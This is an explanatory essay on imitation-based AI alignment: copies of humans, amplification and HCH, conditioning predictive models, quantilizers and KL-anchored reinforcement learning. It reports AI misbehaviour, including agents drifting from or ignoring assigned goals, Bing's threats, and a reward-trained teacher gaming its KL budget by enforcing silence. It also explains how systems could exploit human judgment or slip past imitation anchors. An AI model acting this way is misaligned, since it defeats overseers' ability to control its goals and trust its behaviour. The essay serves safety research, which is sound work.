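A copy of Alice that answers her usual emails at her normal speed stays close to situations she has met before. The most ambitious plans for imitation would put a copy in much stranger situations. In an online debate between Hubinger and Yudkowsky, one participant illustrated such a plan with a hypothetical man called Bob, who is clever and wants the best for humanity. Engineers copy Bob's brain into software and run it at a million times its normal speed. If dangerous AI is a year away, Bob has a million subjective years to think of a way to prevent a disaster and explain it to everyone else. Nobody knows how to copy a brain, so the engineers would train an imitator on Bob's behavior instead.

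### What could happen to Bob

Even a perfect copy of Bob might not stay trustworthy for a million years, because his values could drift. Suppose that in any century he has a 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming someone we would no longer trust, and that he never changes back. The chance that he is still trustworthy after 10,000 centuries is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Keeping that chance at 99% would require a risk of about one in a million per century. Real values may not behave like this, since people also settle into firm convictions and recover from bad ones, but nobody has observed one person for even two centuries.

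Bob would also be alone, because a sentence that takes someone outside five seconds to say would take him almost two months to hear. No friend could talk him out of a bad idea in time. He would have to judge experiences he has never had. The writer Christopher Hitchens reportedly considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique, but quickly changed his mind after undergoing it himself.

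If people outside intend to follow Bob's plan, he has far more power than he has ever had. Carlsmith lists a similar worry about AI systems in general, that better opportunities to seize power give a system more reason to try.

Other people might try to manipulate Bob with false arguments, but he could also come up with such arguments himself. Suppose he considers one new argument a day, and one in ten million is false but would convince him completely. He would have about a 1-in-550 chance of meeting one in a 50-year career, but would meet about 37 in a million years.

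Finally, Bob might realize that he is a copy. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, where Michael Cohen proposed recording households, he accepts that if strange observations would make people suspect they were running on a computer, a faithful copy would suspect it too. Bob might then decide that his promises, marriage and duties belong to somebody else.

Yudkowsky expects the plan to fail before any of this matters, because real imitations of Bob would be imperfect and would kill everyone if they did vast amounts of work. But he adds that complicated enough uses would eventually break even a faithful simulation, because they would break the real Bob. Another participant defended imitation, arguing that copies of people working on AI safety should have prospects at least as good as our own. He noted that this requires the copies to do the kind of research those people would actually do, which rules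 out a million years of solitary thought.

### Human safety problems

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, calls these dangers *human safety problems*. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and he sees no reason to think human values are different. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a comparison of a human to a badly designed AI that has only "passed certain tests for a very narrow distribution of inputs". Outside that range, a person's values might no longer apply, or might give nearly random answers. Dai's examples include people gaining power faster than they can develop morally, new temptations that part of a person can't resist, and moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

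Dai described moral and philosophical reflection as a built-in human safety mechanism. A reader replied that reflection was the dangerous part, since someone whose theory of society requires killing a whole class of people may stop only because it feels wrong. Dai answered that gut feelings also come from a narrow range of experience. If a computer game accidentally evolved creatures that seemed sentient, the player's gut feelings would be a poor basis for deciding whether he could switch it off. Leaving it running wouldn't be a safe default either, since that might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere. Dai later suggested using instinct and reflection as checks on each other.

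Another researcher thought the comparison with machines was too pessimistic, because explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the ones humans evolved in. Dai replied that such reasoning often protects people from manipulation by other people, but would probably fail against a stronger manipulator. He suggested that even human manipulators sometimes succeed, as with Nazism and cults.

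Humanity's record of adapting to new conditions is some evidence in Bob's favor, but societies produced that record. No single mind had to stay sane throughout, because people could argue with one another and each generation started again from childhood.

### What the training data leave open

Suppose Bob's record covers 40 years. One model of him stays decent forever, and another turns cruel after 200 years of work. They differ only outside the record, so the log loss can't separate them, and Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged:

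$$\frac{P(\text{steady}\mid\text{record})}{P(\text{turns cruel}\mid\text{record})}=\frac{P(\text{steady})}{P(\text{turns cruel})}$$

The learner's choice between these models therefore depends on its prior. A prior that favors simple models would probably favor the one in which Bob stays steady, because it needs no extra rule for when he changes. But it would favor that model even if the real Bob would turn cruel.

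Perfect prediction would remove this uncertainty without making the system safe. If the real Bob would turn cruel after 200 years, a perfect imitator would too, and imitating him would fail Hubinger's test.

Plaut argues in *generalization and caution agenda* that AI systems in general settings will inevitably meet conditions unlike their training. He wants them to detect this and act cautiously, for example by asking for help. The imitator designed by Cohen and colleagues already asks for help when its models disagree. But it can only ask today's Bob, who doesn't know what he would do after 200 years of work, so he can only read about the situation and decide what to do now.

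### A person with amnesia and a notebook

Cohen's household design also calls in a human when the imitator is unsure, meaning it expects to learn enough from seeing what the human does. The person who steps in may have read only the last hundred or so actions.

A reader of *Just Imitate Humans?* argues that the real humans the imitator learns from don't remember most of the project, so the most accurate models describe people who know only what they have just read. Even a perfect imitator would then act like a programmer who has amnesia between steps but can read old work and leave notes. Cohen agreed with this description.

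Bob's amnesia prevents several of the problems above. Each decision comes from a model of a man who slept at home last night and has spent a few minutes on the task. Loneliness and resentment have no time to build up, and Bob never accumulates 200 years of memories.

The amnesia also makes the copy less capable. Cohen withdrew his suggestion that copies could learn new skills from a textbook, and the reader pointed out that someone with only notes can't program as well as someone with a memory. Cohen hoped to limit the loss by making a single action a large chunk of a program, including detailed comments in the code, and letting the person stepping in search for the request that started the project. But Bob would still lose any insight he couldn't write down.

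Another complication is that the real Bob remembers the times he stepped in. If humans take one step in 1,000, the imitator will assign a probability of roughly 1 in 1,000 to Bob remembering the previous step. Telling the imitator which steps humans took would correct this.

The notes can also change even if Bob doesn't. If each shift has a 1-in-1,000 chance of misstating the purpose of the project, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 shifts will. Later shifts may then work sincerely toward the wrong goal.

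### Drift in long runs of language models

Language models can pick up a wrong goal from a record in this way. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models manage a simulated investment fund. They told the models to maximize profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pushed them to reduce emissions instead. A drift score of 0 meant that all the money was in stocks that served the assigned goal, and 1 meant that none was. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but every newer model stayed close to 0.

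The researchers then had newer models take over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the assigned goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

Some models also kept acting as they had before instead of following new instructions. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, Menon and colleagues told it to minimize emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched. A second simulation, in which models ranked emergency-room patients, suggested that the effect of an inherited record depends heavily on the setting.

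*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift in agents that act over hundreds or thousands of steps. In *commitment drift*, the goal is missing from the material the agent later works with. In *binding drift*, the goal is still there, but the agent loses track of what it refers to. An amnesiac Bob who rereads his purpose at every shift has some protection against commitment drift, but binding drift could still lead him to read "protect this patient" and protect the wrong one.

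The experiments show that a model that behaves well from a clean start may behave badly when it continues someone else's record, so testing each shift of Bob separately would not be enough. They don't show how a person's values would change, because none of these models is a pure imitator and 30 steps is far shorter than a million years.

### Whether a copy could learn for years

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that imitation could produce a Bob who makes progress for a million years. He debated this with Cole Wyeth, whose plan for safe AI relies on the claim that pure imitation is probably safe. Byrnes argued that people figure things out over weeks, months and years, and that an imitator trained on their behavior would not. He thinks a language model can capture, within a single context window, how people work something out over seconds, but not how they come to understand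 a new field.

Byrnes gave the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. Suppose developers train it at chess up to a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and then train an imitator on the full history of its improvement. Byrnes felt strongly that the imitator could not keep improving to 3500 without further training. Wyeth thought a future imitator could, if it had access to the same simulator and played about as many games.

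Developers could add another way of learning, but Byrnes pointed out that the result would no longer be a pure imitator. He imagined an agent that copies *Pac-Man* players who are nice to the ghosts. If it then learns to maximize its score, it will soon stop being nice. Wyeth replied that he wanted no second objective, because people learn, and an imitator that is faithful over long periods should learn as they do. He conceded that current methods aren't faithful enough for his plan.

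If Byrnes is right, the copy cannot do the work that justified running it for so long. It can if Wyeth is right, but Bob's experience changes what he wants as well as what he knows, so an imitator that faithfully reproduces how he learns over centuries would reproduce those changes too. The amnesia design avoids the changes by giving up most of the learning.

Byrnes credits imitation with making language models fairly benign. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that kind behavior in human writing usually doesn't turn into betrayal when circumstances change, and that pretraining carries this pattern over into models' behavior. He adds that models may not generalize as people do, citing the death threats made by an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. He expects the most powerful future systems to learn mainly from rewards, without this protection.

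### How human a safe system has to be

Carlsmith questions whether safe motives need to be human-like. By "human-like" he means built from concepts that people use, even if no person has the motive. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would count, provided it understood paperclips as people do. He imagines another AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in every test but differs from it in some unusual cases. This AI could still be safe if the two concepts also agree in the situations it meets. Similarly, image classifiers can recognize cats in new photos, even though they misclassify some altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person.

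This weakens the case for copying Bob faithfully. We can predict people in situations where we have seen people act, but nobody has seen how a person acts after 200 years of work. A less human system that developers had tested in conditions close to its actual job might be a better choice. Carlsmith still doesn't recommend strange motives. He thinks they make behavior harder to predict and that relying on them in systems smarter than people is extremely dangerous.

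He also notes that standard arguments about the fragility of human values apply within a single life. According to these arguments, a slightly wrong set of values leads to disaster if a powerful agent pursues it hard enough. If so, the small differences between Bob's values at 30 and at 60 should also be enough to cause a disaster. Either the arguments exaggerate the danger, or we should also worry about giving people that much power.

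### Short shifts, controlled inputs and the treatment of copies

One remedy is to reset the copy before it can change much. Engineers could replace Bob's million years with 365 million separate days, each starting from the same state. This limits drift and gives Bob less time to talk himself into a terrible idea. It works only if people can divide the problem into one-day pieces, and someone still has to check the notes passed between runs.

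Operators can also control what the copies see. Cohen argues that if the inputs keep resembling those that real households received, any conscious copy will believe it is a real person. But households record ordinary tasks, not efforts to prevent an AI disaster. The operators would have to disguise that work or accept that some copies will realize what they are. For example, a copy that manages other copies would have good reason to suspect that it is a copy too.

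Cohen saw this control as a reason for optimism. Operators could watch everything the copies did and reward them at almost no cost, which he called "a dictator's dream". But as the reader in *Just Imitate Humans?* objected, that much power could corrupt the operators' values, and they would then have a human safety problem of their own.

The copies might also have experiences. Cohen was very uncertain about consciousness, but he wrote that creating simulated people who might feel imprisoned would already be close to an existential catastrophe. He thought developers could prevent this by designing the training data carefully. If they record happy people who take regular time off, the copies should feel well rested at work, even if nobody simulates their time off.

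A copy of Bob that is reset every day can feel well rested and still not be free, and if the copies are conscious, the reset might be more like death than sleep. How the operators treat the copies also matters for safety, because a faithful copy that discovered its treatment would react as Bob would. Asking the real Bob for permission beforehand would only partly help, because the copies would never get to go home after the recording as he does.

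## Getting more than human ability from imitation

The log loss trains the engineers' copy of Bob only to do what Bob would do, however long they run it. The copy can work faster than he does, and a copy of many people can average out their random errors or combine their specialties. But the objective doesn't reward answers better than the demonstrators would give. Developers who want better answers have to add something to imitation, and then they need a new argument that the result is safe.

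Hubinger describes the pressure in terms of two kinds of competitiveness. An approach has *training competitiveness* if a team with a reasonable lead could use it to train a system without losing that lead. It has *performance competitiveness* if the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. He points out that building nothing is quite safe, but it doesn't prevent whatever would have happened anyway.

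### Copying a person who can consult the copy

Suppose the dental practice wants to know whether to join an insurer's new scheme. Alice can't work this out in ten minutes, but she could if she had helpers. *Imitative amplification* trains a model to answer as she would if she could consult the model itself. One round of training goes like this:

1. Developers start with a model *M* that imitates the answers Alice gives in ten minutes by herself.
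2. They give Alice the question about the scheme and let her put smaller questions to *M*, such as how many patients the insurer covers and what it pays for a filling. She combines the replies into an answer. Hubinger writes Amp(*M*) for Alice working with *M* in this way.
3. They repeat this with many questions and train *M*, under the log loss, to give Amp(*M*)'s answers directly.
4. The improved *M* becomes Alice's helper in the next round.

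If the imitation is perfect, then after one round *M* answers as Alice would with help from copies of herself. After two rounds, those copies have helpers too. If Alice always asks three questions, then after ten rounds *M* gives the answer that a tree of 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3¹⁰ = 88,573 Alices would give. At ten minutes each, that is more than seven years of full-time work. Alice doesn't have to take part in every example, because *M* can stand in for her much of the time.

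Training stops changing the model once *M* answers exactly as Amp(*M*) does. At that point *M* behaves like Alice consulting *M*, which behaves like Alice consulting Alice consulting *M*, and so on. Christiano calls this infinite tree *HCH*, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Reaching it would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

The equation *M* = Amp(*M*) doesn't guarantee good answers. If Alice always forwarded the question and copied the reply, every model would satisfy the equation. The tree is useful only if the people in it keep breaking questions into easier ones until somebody can answer them alone. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*, which announced the broader technique, reported experiments only on simple algorithmic tasks.

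### Why Hubinger prefers imitation to approval or debate

Hubinger argues that imitative amplification has a strong claim to being outer aligned at optimum because we know its optimum is HCH, a tree of humans. We can therefore think about what each person would do and how they would interact. He compares it with two alternatives whose optima are much harder to describe.

*Approval-based amplification* rewards the model for answers that Alice, helped by the model, would rate highly. Alice's helpers are also models trained to win approval, so the tree alternates between people and systems trying to please them. The best model therefore wouldn't necessarily give the answers HCH most approves of. Hubinger thinks such systems would learn to exploit human judgment, as people already do. Alice could write her own answer first and then rate how close the model's answer comes to it, but he doubts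 this would solve the problem, since reading the model's answer could change how she rates it.

*Debate* has two AI systems argue before a human judge, so that each can expose the other's tricks. Hubinger objects that a false claim can be easier to defend than a true one, for instance because it offers fewer points to attack. More fundamentally, nobody knows what perfect play looks like in a game where superhuman players can show a person any text they like.

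This argument shows that we can reason about HCH, but not that HCH would behave well. Hubinger is optimistic because he trusts the people in the tree. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*, he says that developers could leave hard philosophical questions about what is good to a huge tree of humans. Alice's copies would then have to work out what we want, and they may have no better answer than she does.

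### Whether good people make a good tree

One reader of Hubinger's argument replied that human society is also a bunch of humans, and it often does things that no intelligent person would choose. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about understanding. In his example, good people operate a large computer by hand, each writing symbols according to rules. None of them knows what the computer is calculating, so their goodness doesn't influence the calculation.

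He thinks HCH could become such a computer. Suppose each copy works for one day, starts out knowing arithmetic, and can learn algebra by evening. Yudkowsky asks how a tree of such copies could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that requires calculus. If the copies understand the method, he wants to know how they came to understand it. If they don't, they are running a program they can't supervise.

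Christiano replied that a system becomes misaligned because something in it optimizes for the wrong result. He hopes to start with people who don't do this and combine them in ways that add ability without introducing such optimization. He said this argument doesn't depend on the idea that good parts make a good whole. He agreed that the scheme fails if the people end up running a misaligned optimizer. He saw the dispute as being about whether people can break hard thinking into small pieces, and he wanted experiments to settle it.

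A harmful message could also spread through the tree. One copy of Alice might come across a misleading argument or a blackmail threat, be won over, and pass it up to whoever asked her the question. Suppose each of the 88,573 Alices has a 1-in-10,000 chance of starting this, and a corrupted copy wins over the person above her with some fixed probability:

| Chance of winning over the person above | Chance that the Alice at the top is corrupted |
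|---|---|
| 20% | about 1 in 4,000 |
| 50% | about 1.7% |
| 90% | about 94% |

In a tree where everyone asks three questions, the danger grows with each level if this chance is above one third. A tree of copies of one person is especially vulnerable, because an argument that convinces one copy of Alice will probably convince the next.

Designers could limit each person to very short messages, which leave less room for harmful content. But people who see only fragments may have to follow rules mechanically to do complicated work, which worries Yudkowsky. Hubinger doubts that a tree restricted this way could do much.

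Hubinger responds to these objections by proposing to give the people in the tree careful instructions, including not to carry out programs they don't understand. If this makes the tree less useful, he counts that as a loss of competitiveness, not alignment. A reader replied that HCH is trivially aligned by this standard, because its members could agree to answer only arithmetic questions. Hubinger accepted the point and restated his view that a tree of real people with careful instructions is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned. He would rather ask about HCH for a specific person than HCH at a specific level of ability, because nobody knows what strange instructions a given level would require.

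That restatement is reasonable, but it makes the claim much weaker. The developers in step 2 wanted the tree because Alice couldn't answer alone. If the tree can beat Alice only without the instructions that make it safe, the safe tree is no use to them. Hubinger also mentions that a tree might never reproduce a flash of insight, which comes to one person after long thought and doesn't divide into smaller questions.

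### The move to approval

Christiano and Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to divide up reasoning, later moved from imitative to approval-based amplification. A participant in an email conversation with Christiano, Hubinger and the researcher William Saunders reported the reasons for the move. Christiano mainly worried that the amplified person would become too capable for the model to imitate. If 88,573 Alices write an answer that the model is too small to reproduce, its closest imitation might not be any good. The block-stacking robot had the same problem, since the closest it could get to imitating the person was to copy her failures. The participant suggested that the amplified Alice could adjust her answers to what the model can learn, as a teacher does for a child, by trying harder material and returning to simpler material when the model stops learning.

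Saunders thought approval was easier to test with real people, partly because imitation needs such large trees. He also believed approval-based training could be outer aligned, but he hadn't yet written out the argument, so Hubinger's objection remained unanswered. Saunders still leaned toward imitation wherever it works.

Imitation and approval may be more alike than they look. *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019) describes an approval version in which the system searches for the answer the amplified overseer would rate highest. A person in HCH could run the same search by asking for a thousand candidate answers and having her helpers rate them. Faithful imitation would then reproduce a search for approval, with all its dangers. Forbidding such searches keeps the methods distinct, but William_S worried that many problems can't be solved without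 them.

Yudkowsky raises a different difficulty, which is that copying a person exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, a Go program whose play scholars can't tell apart from a famous master's is harder to build than one that beats him. By the time developers could copy Alice exactly, they would already have a system far more capable than she is, and they would need some other reason to trust it. Yudkowsky still finds the idea of exact imitation exciting, and he agrees that an exact copy of a decent person would avoid the usual dangers of training on rewards.

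An inexact copy might be enough if the errors were harmless. Yudkowsky would accept a copy that was slightly less clever than Christiano but otherwise identical to him. He wouldn't accept one that merely seemed human to a judge, since it could have any dangerous property that judges can't detect. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation isn't plausible and said his approach doesn't depend on it. He planned instead to have a more capable overseer inspect how the model reached its decisions. The scheme's safety then depends on that inspection rather than on the model doing what a human would have done.

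### Predicting work that nobody has done yet

Developers can also ask a model for something humans haven't produced but might. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) suggests showing a model that a researcher has started a project and asking what the outcome looks like a year later. To answer well, the model has to work out what the researcher would have discovered. If it can do this for a long chain of research, its users get results that no human has reached yet.

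Imitation copies a demonstrator, whereas here the developer describes a situation and the model infers what would produce the text that comes next. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that an advanced language model simulates only one author at a time, because what people write depends so much on their surroundings. They compare training data to the output of a camera. A good predictor needs a model of the world in front of the camera, including the writer's colleagues and equipment, and events in the news.

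The safety of the answer therefore depends on whether the model predicts a human or an AI author. Suppose someone asks for a paper that presents a cure for gum disease. The model predicts that AI systems write 10% of dental papers and that an AI is 20 times as likely as a human to find a cure. By the same calculation as for the fraudsters' emails, the chance that it writes the paper as an AI would is about 69%. If it predicted that AI systems write half of all dental papers, the chance would be 95%. Asking for more impressive work therefore makes the model more likely to imitate an AI that nobody has checked. Hubinger and colleagues regard this as one of the most serious risks of the approach, and propose wording the conditions so that the model predicts humans.

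That is hard because a prompt can supply only observations. If the prompt includes "written by human researchers", the model conditions only on that line appearing in the text, and an AI could have written it. Web addresses or other labels attached to the training data would help, though someone could fake those too. The model also learned from past text, so it may not generalize well to the future.

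Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless called conditioning the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman ability from language models. If the model does predict a trustworthy person, the argument for copying that person still applies, as do the doubts about how she would behave in an unfamiliar situation. But nobody can check the prediction, because there is no record of the imagined researcher's year. AI systems also now write part of the text that new models learn from, which makes it harder to assume that the predicted author is human.

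### Choosing among things a person might do

A more cautious way to improve on Alice is to pick from what she might have done anyway. A faithful copy of Alice could draft 1,000 replies to an email, and the practice could send the one that scores highest for patient satisfaction. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studied an idealized version that she called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks actions by expected usefulness and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, weighting each action by how likely a human would be to take it.

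Write γ(*a*) for the human's probability of action *a* and *Q*(*a*) for the quantilizer's. Actions outside the top fraction have probability zero, and the rest become at most 1/*q* times as likely as before. So for any cost *c*(*a*) that is never negative,

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

If Alice's own behavior has an expected cost of 10⁻⁶, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.001 has an expected cost of at most 10⁻³. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are costly or why. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. Searching hard for the highest-scoring apple might lead straight to the rotten one.

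The guarantee preserves part of the original safety case. A quantilizer never does anything that Alice would never do, and it does things she rarely does at most 1/*q* times as often as she does. It also inherits her faults. A badly chosen score could make its expected cost as high as the bound allows.

Repeating the choice weakens the guarantee quickly. If the copy picks from the better half of Alice's possible replies in each of 50 emails, a particular series of replies can become 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as likely. A series of choices can also be dangerous even if each choice is harmless. For example, a program might buy or sell one share every minute. If another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and runs them as a program, they could encode a dangerous AI. Picking from the top fraction of whole conversations would restore the factor of 1/*q*, but the copy would then have to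 draft complete conversations before the patient had replied to anything.

The human actions also have to vary. If a very accurate model predicts that Alice will almost certainly write one particular reply, the quantilizer has little to choose from.

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens when the score leaves something out. Suppose the missing part can only be harmful and does *k* harm on average when humans act. A quantilizer's true performance is then at least its expected score minus *k*/*q*. If the missing part can be either a large benefit or a large harm, Carey shows that only pure imitation keeps a guarantee, because benefits in the human record can cancel out equally large harms. For example, Alice's urgent warnings might save some patients' teeth and needlessly frighten others, with no effect on average. A quantilizer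 whose score favored the needlessly frightening warnings would keep only those.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three games with misleading scores. In one, a car was supposed to reach a finish line but earned points for being far to the right, so a system trained on the points parked on the right-hand hill. Quantilizers did better than systems that maximized the score in all three games. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two, including pinball, the only game where the theory offers a guarantee. They did clearly better than imitation only in the third, where a simulated robot hops, and only at the strictest setting, *q* = 0.01. Carey's quantilizers were small networks trained to copy the best demonstrations, so they only approximated ideal quantilizers.

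*Quantilizers and Generative Models* questions whether the method is worth the extra computation. Choosing the best of 1,000 drafts takes 1,000 times the computation of writing one and supplies only about 10 bits of selection, since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. Using the same computation for a larger model might help more. The most impressive drafts are also the ones a normal person is least likely to write, so strict selection could favor drafts from an imitated genius or from an AI pretending to be human. A commenter replied that quantilizers don't need to be safer than imitators, because their purpose is to be safer than maximizers. Training a new model on the selected drafts would avoid drafting 1,000 replies to every email, but a reply published by Forethought, a research organization, describes how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

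### Rewards with an imitator as anchor

Developers of language models more often use reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from an imitator. The system earns its reward minus β times its KL divergence from the imitator, so a small β gives the reward more influence. According to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), the best policy under this objective is the imitator's own distribution with more weight on rewarded actions:

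$$\pi(a)=\frac{p(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{\sum_{b}p(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the imitator's probability and *r* is the reward. Suppose the practice gives 1 point for offering a slot and 0 for asking a question, and mistakenly gives 2 for marking an appointment as moved without telling the patient. The copy of Alice does the last of these once in a million emails.

| β | Offers a slot | Asks a question | Moves it silently | KL from the imitator (nats) |
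|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 70% | 30% | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 5.5% | 0.001% | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 96.9% | 0.002% | 3.1% | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 0.1% | almost 0% | 99.9% | 13.8 |

A limit on KL divergence from the imitator keeps an action at probability zero if the imitator never takes it, but can let a rare action become the most likely one. The limit is also looser than a quantilizer's cap, because it restricts only an average. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/22,026 stays within 10 nats of its imitator and can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most 2.2%. A system restricted only by the 10-nat limit can raise it to about 76%.

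This happens even when the imitator is a perfect copy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* identifies a further problem when the imitator is learned from data. Suppose Alice would never send records to an insurer, but her imitator is uncertain and gives this a 1% chance. The KL divergence from Alice to the imitator is only 0.01 nats. A system that sends records 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from Alice. Training makes the divergence from Alice to the imitator small, but the safety argument needs the divergence from the system to Alice to be small.

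The problem is worse in new situations. Suppose nobody has ever emailed the practice in Welsh. For every model of Alice, there is another that agrees with it until the first Welsh email and then does whatever maximizes the reward. Both fit her record equally well, so a careful imitator keeps a little weight on the version that switches. If describing the switch takes an extra 500 bits, that weight is about 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ of the total, so the imitator alone would practically never act this way.

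A system trained on rewards can seek out this possibility. Once the system starts acting like the version that switches, the imitator predicts more of the same behavior, so continuing adds almost no divergence. The whole change adds about 347 nats (500 × ln 2), or 0.00035 nats per action over a million actions, which could easily fit within a per-action limit. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence.

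More data doesn't help much either. It makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions despite enormous datasets. Their proof concerns an ideal learner that considers every computable model, and nobody can build such a learner. The result also implies catastrophe only if the highest rewards require dangerous behavior and the system is clever enough to find it.

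To test whether something similar happens in practice, they trained a language model to play a teacher. An automatic rater scored how positive a simulated student's replies were, and the teacher's reward depended on that score. The open model Mixtral played the student and also served as the imitator from which the teacher's KL divergence was measured. The KL budget was fixed at 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

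With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then did the same, and the rater gave each empty reply half a point. Because empty replies are short, the teacher could collect many of them before the conversation reached its maximum length. It used most of its nats early, to establish the silence, and very few to maintain it. With 10 nats, it produced this silence only some of the time. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained model to the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time.

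A budget of 10 nats is enough to make something that happens once in 22,026 conversations happen every time. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,026 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so they conclude that the system was further from human behavior than from the imitator. They are guessing about the training data, and internet text may well contain broken transcripts with empty turns. The experiment also used models that are now old, and silence wasn't the kind of reward-maximizing plan the theory describes. But it does show a system using part of its budget once to enter a simple pattern, then using little more to stay in it.

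Some readers of a forum post about the work by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues questioned how general the problem is. One argued that if a system can tell what would earn a reward in a new situation, it can probably also tell what behavior would be normal there. Another suggested checking whether a summary of the conversation looks normal, as well as whether each word does; a summary of the silent lesson would immediately look odd.

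Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the anchor with the cautious imitator that asks for help. They summarize the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". As long as the true model of Alice stays in the imitator's top set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than she does, so a system that stays within a given KL limit of the imitator also stays within that limit of Alice.

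Nobody knows how to build this imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step toward it, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might not include the model that matters. They also accept a limit on ability, hoping for a system that is "decently-superhuman" but not the best possible.

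That limit may make the system less useful. A reader of the forum post noted that people can recognize a cure for malaria even if they would not have taken the steps toward it themselves. The cautious system would stop at each such step and ask a human, who may not know whether the step is brilliant or dangerous.
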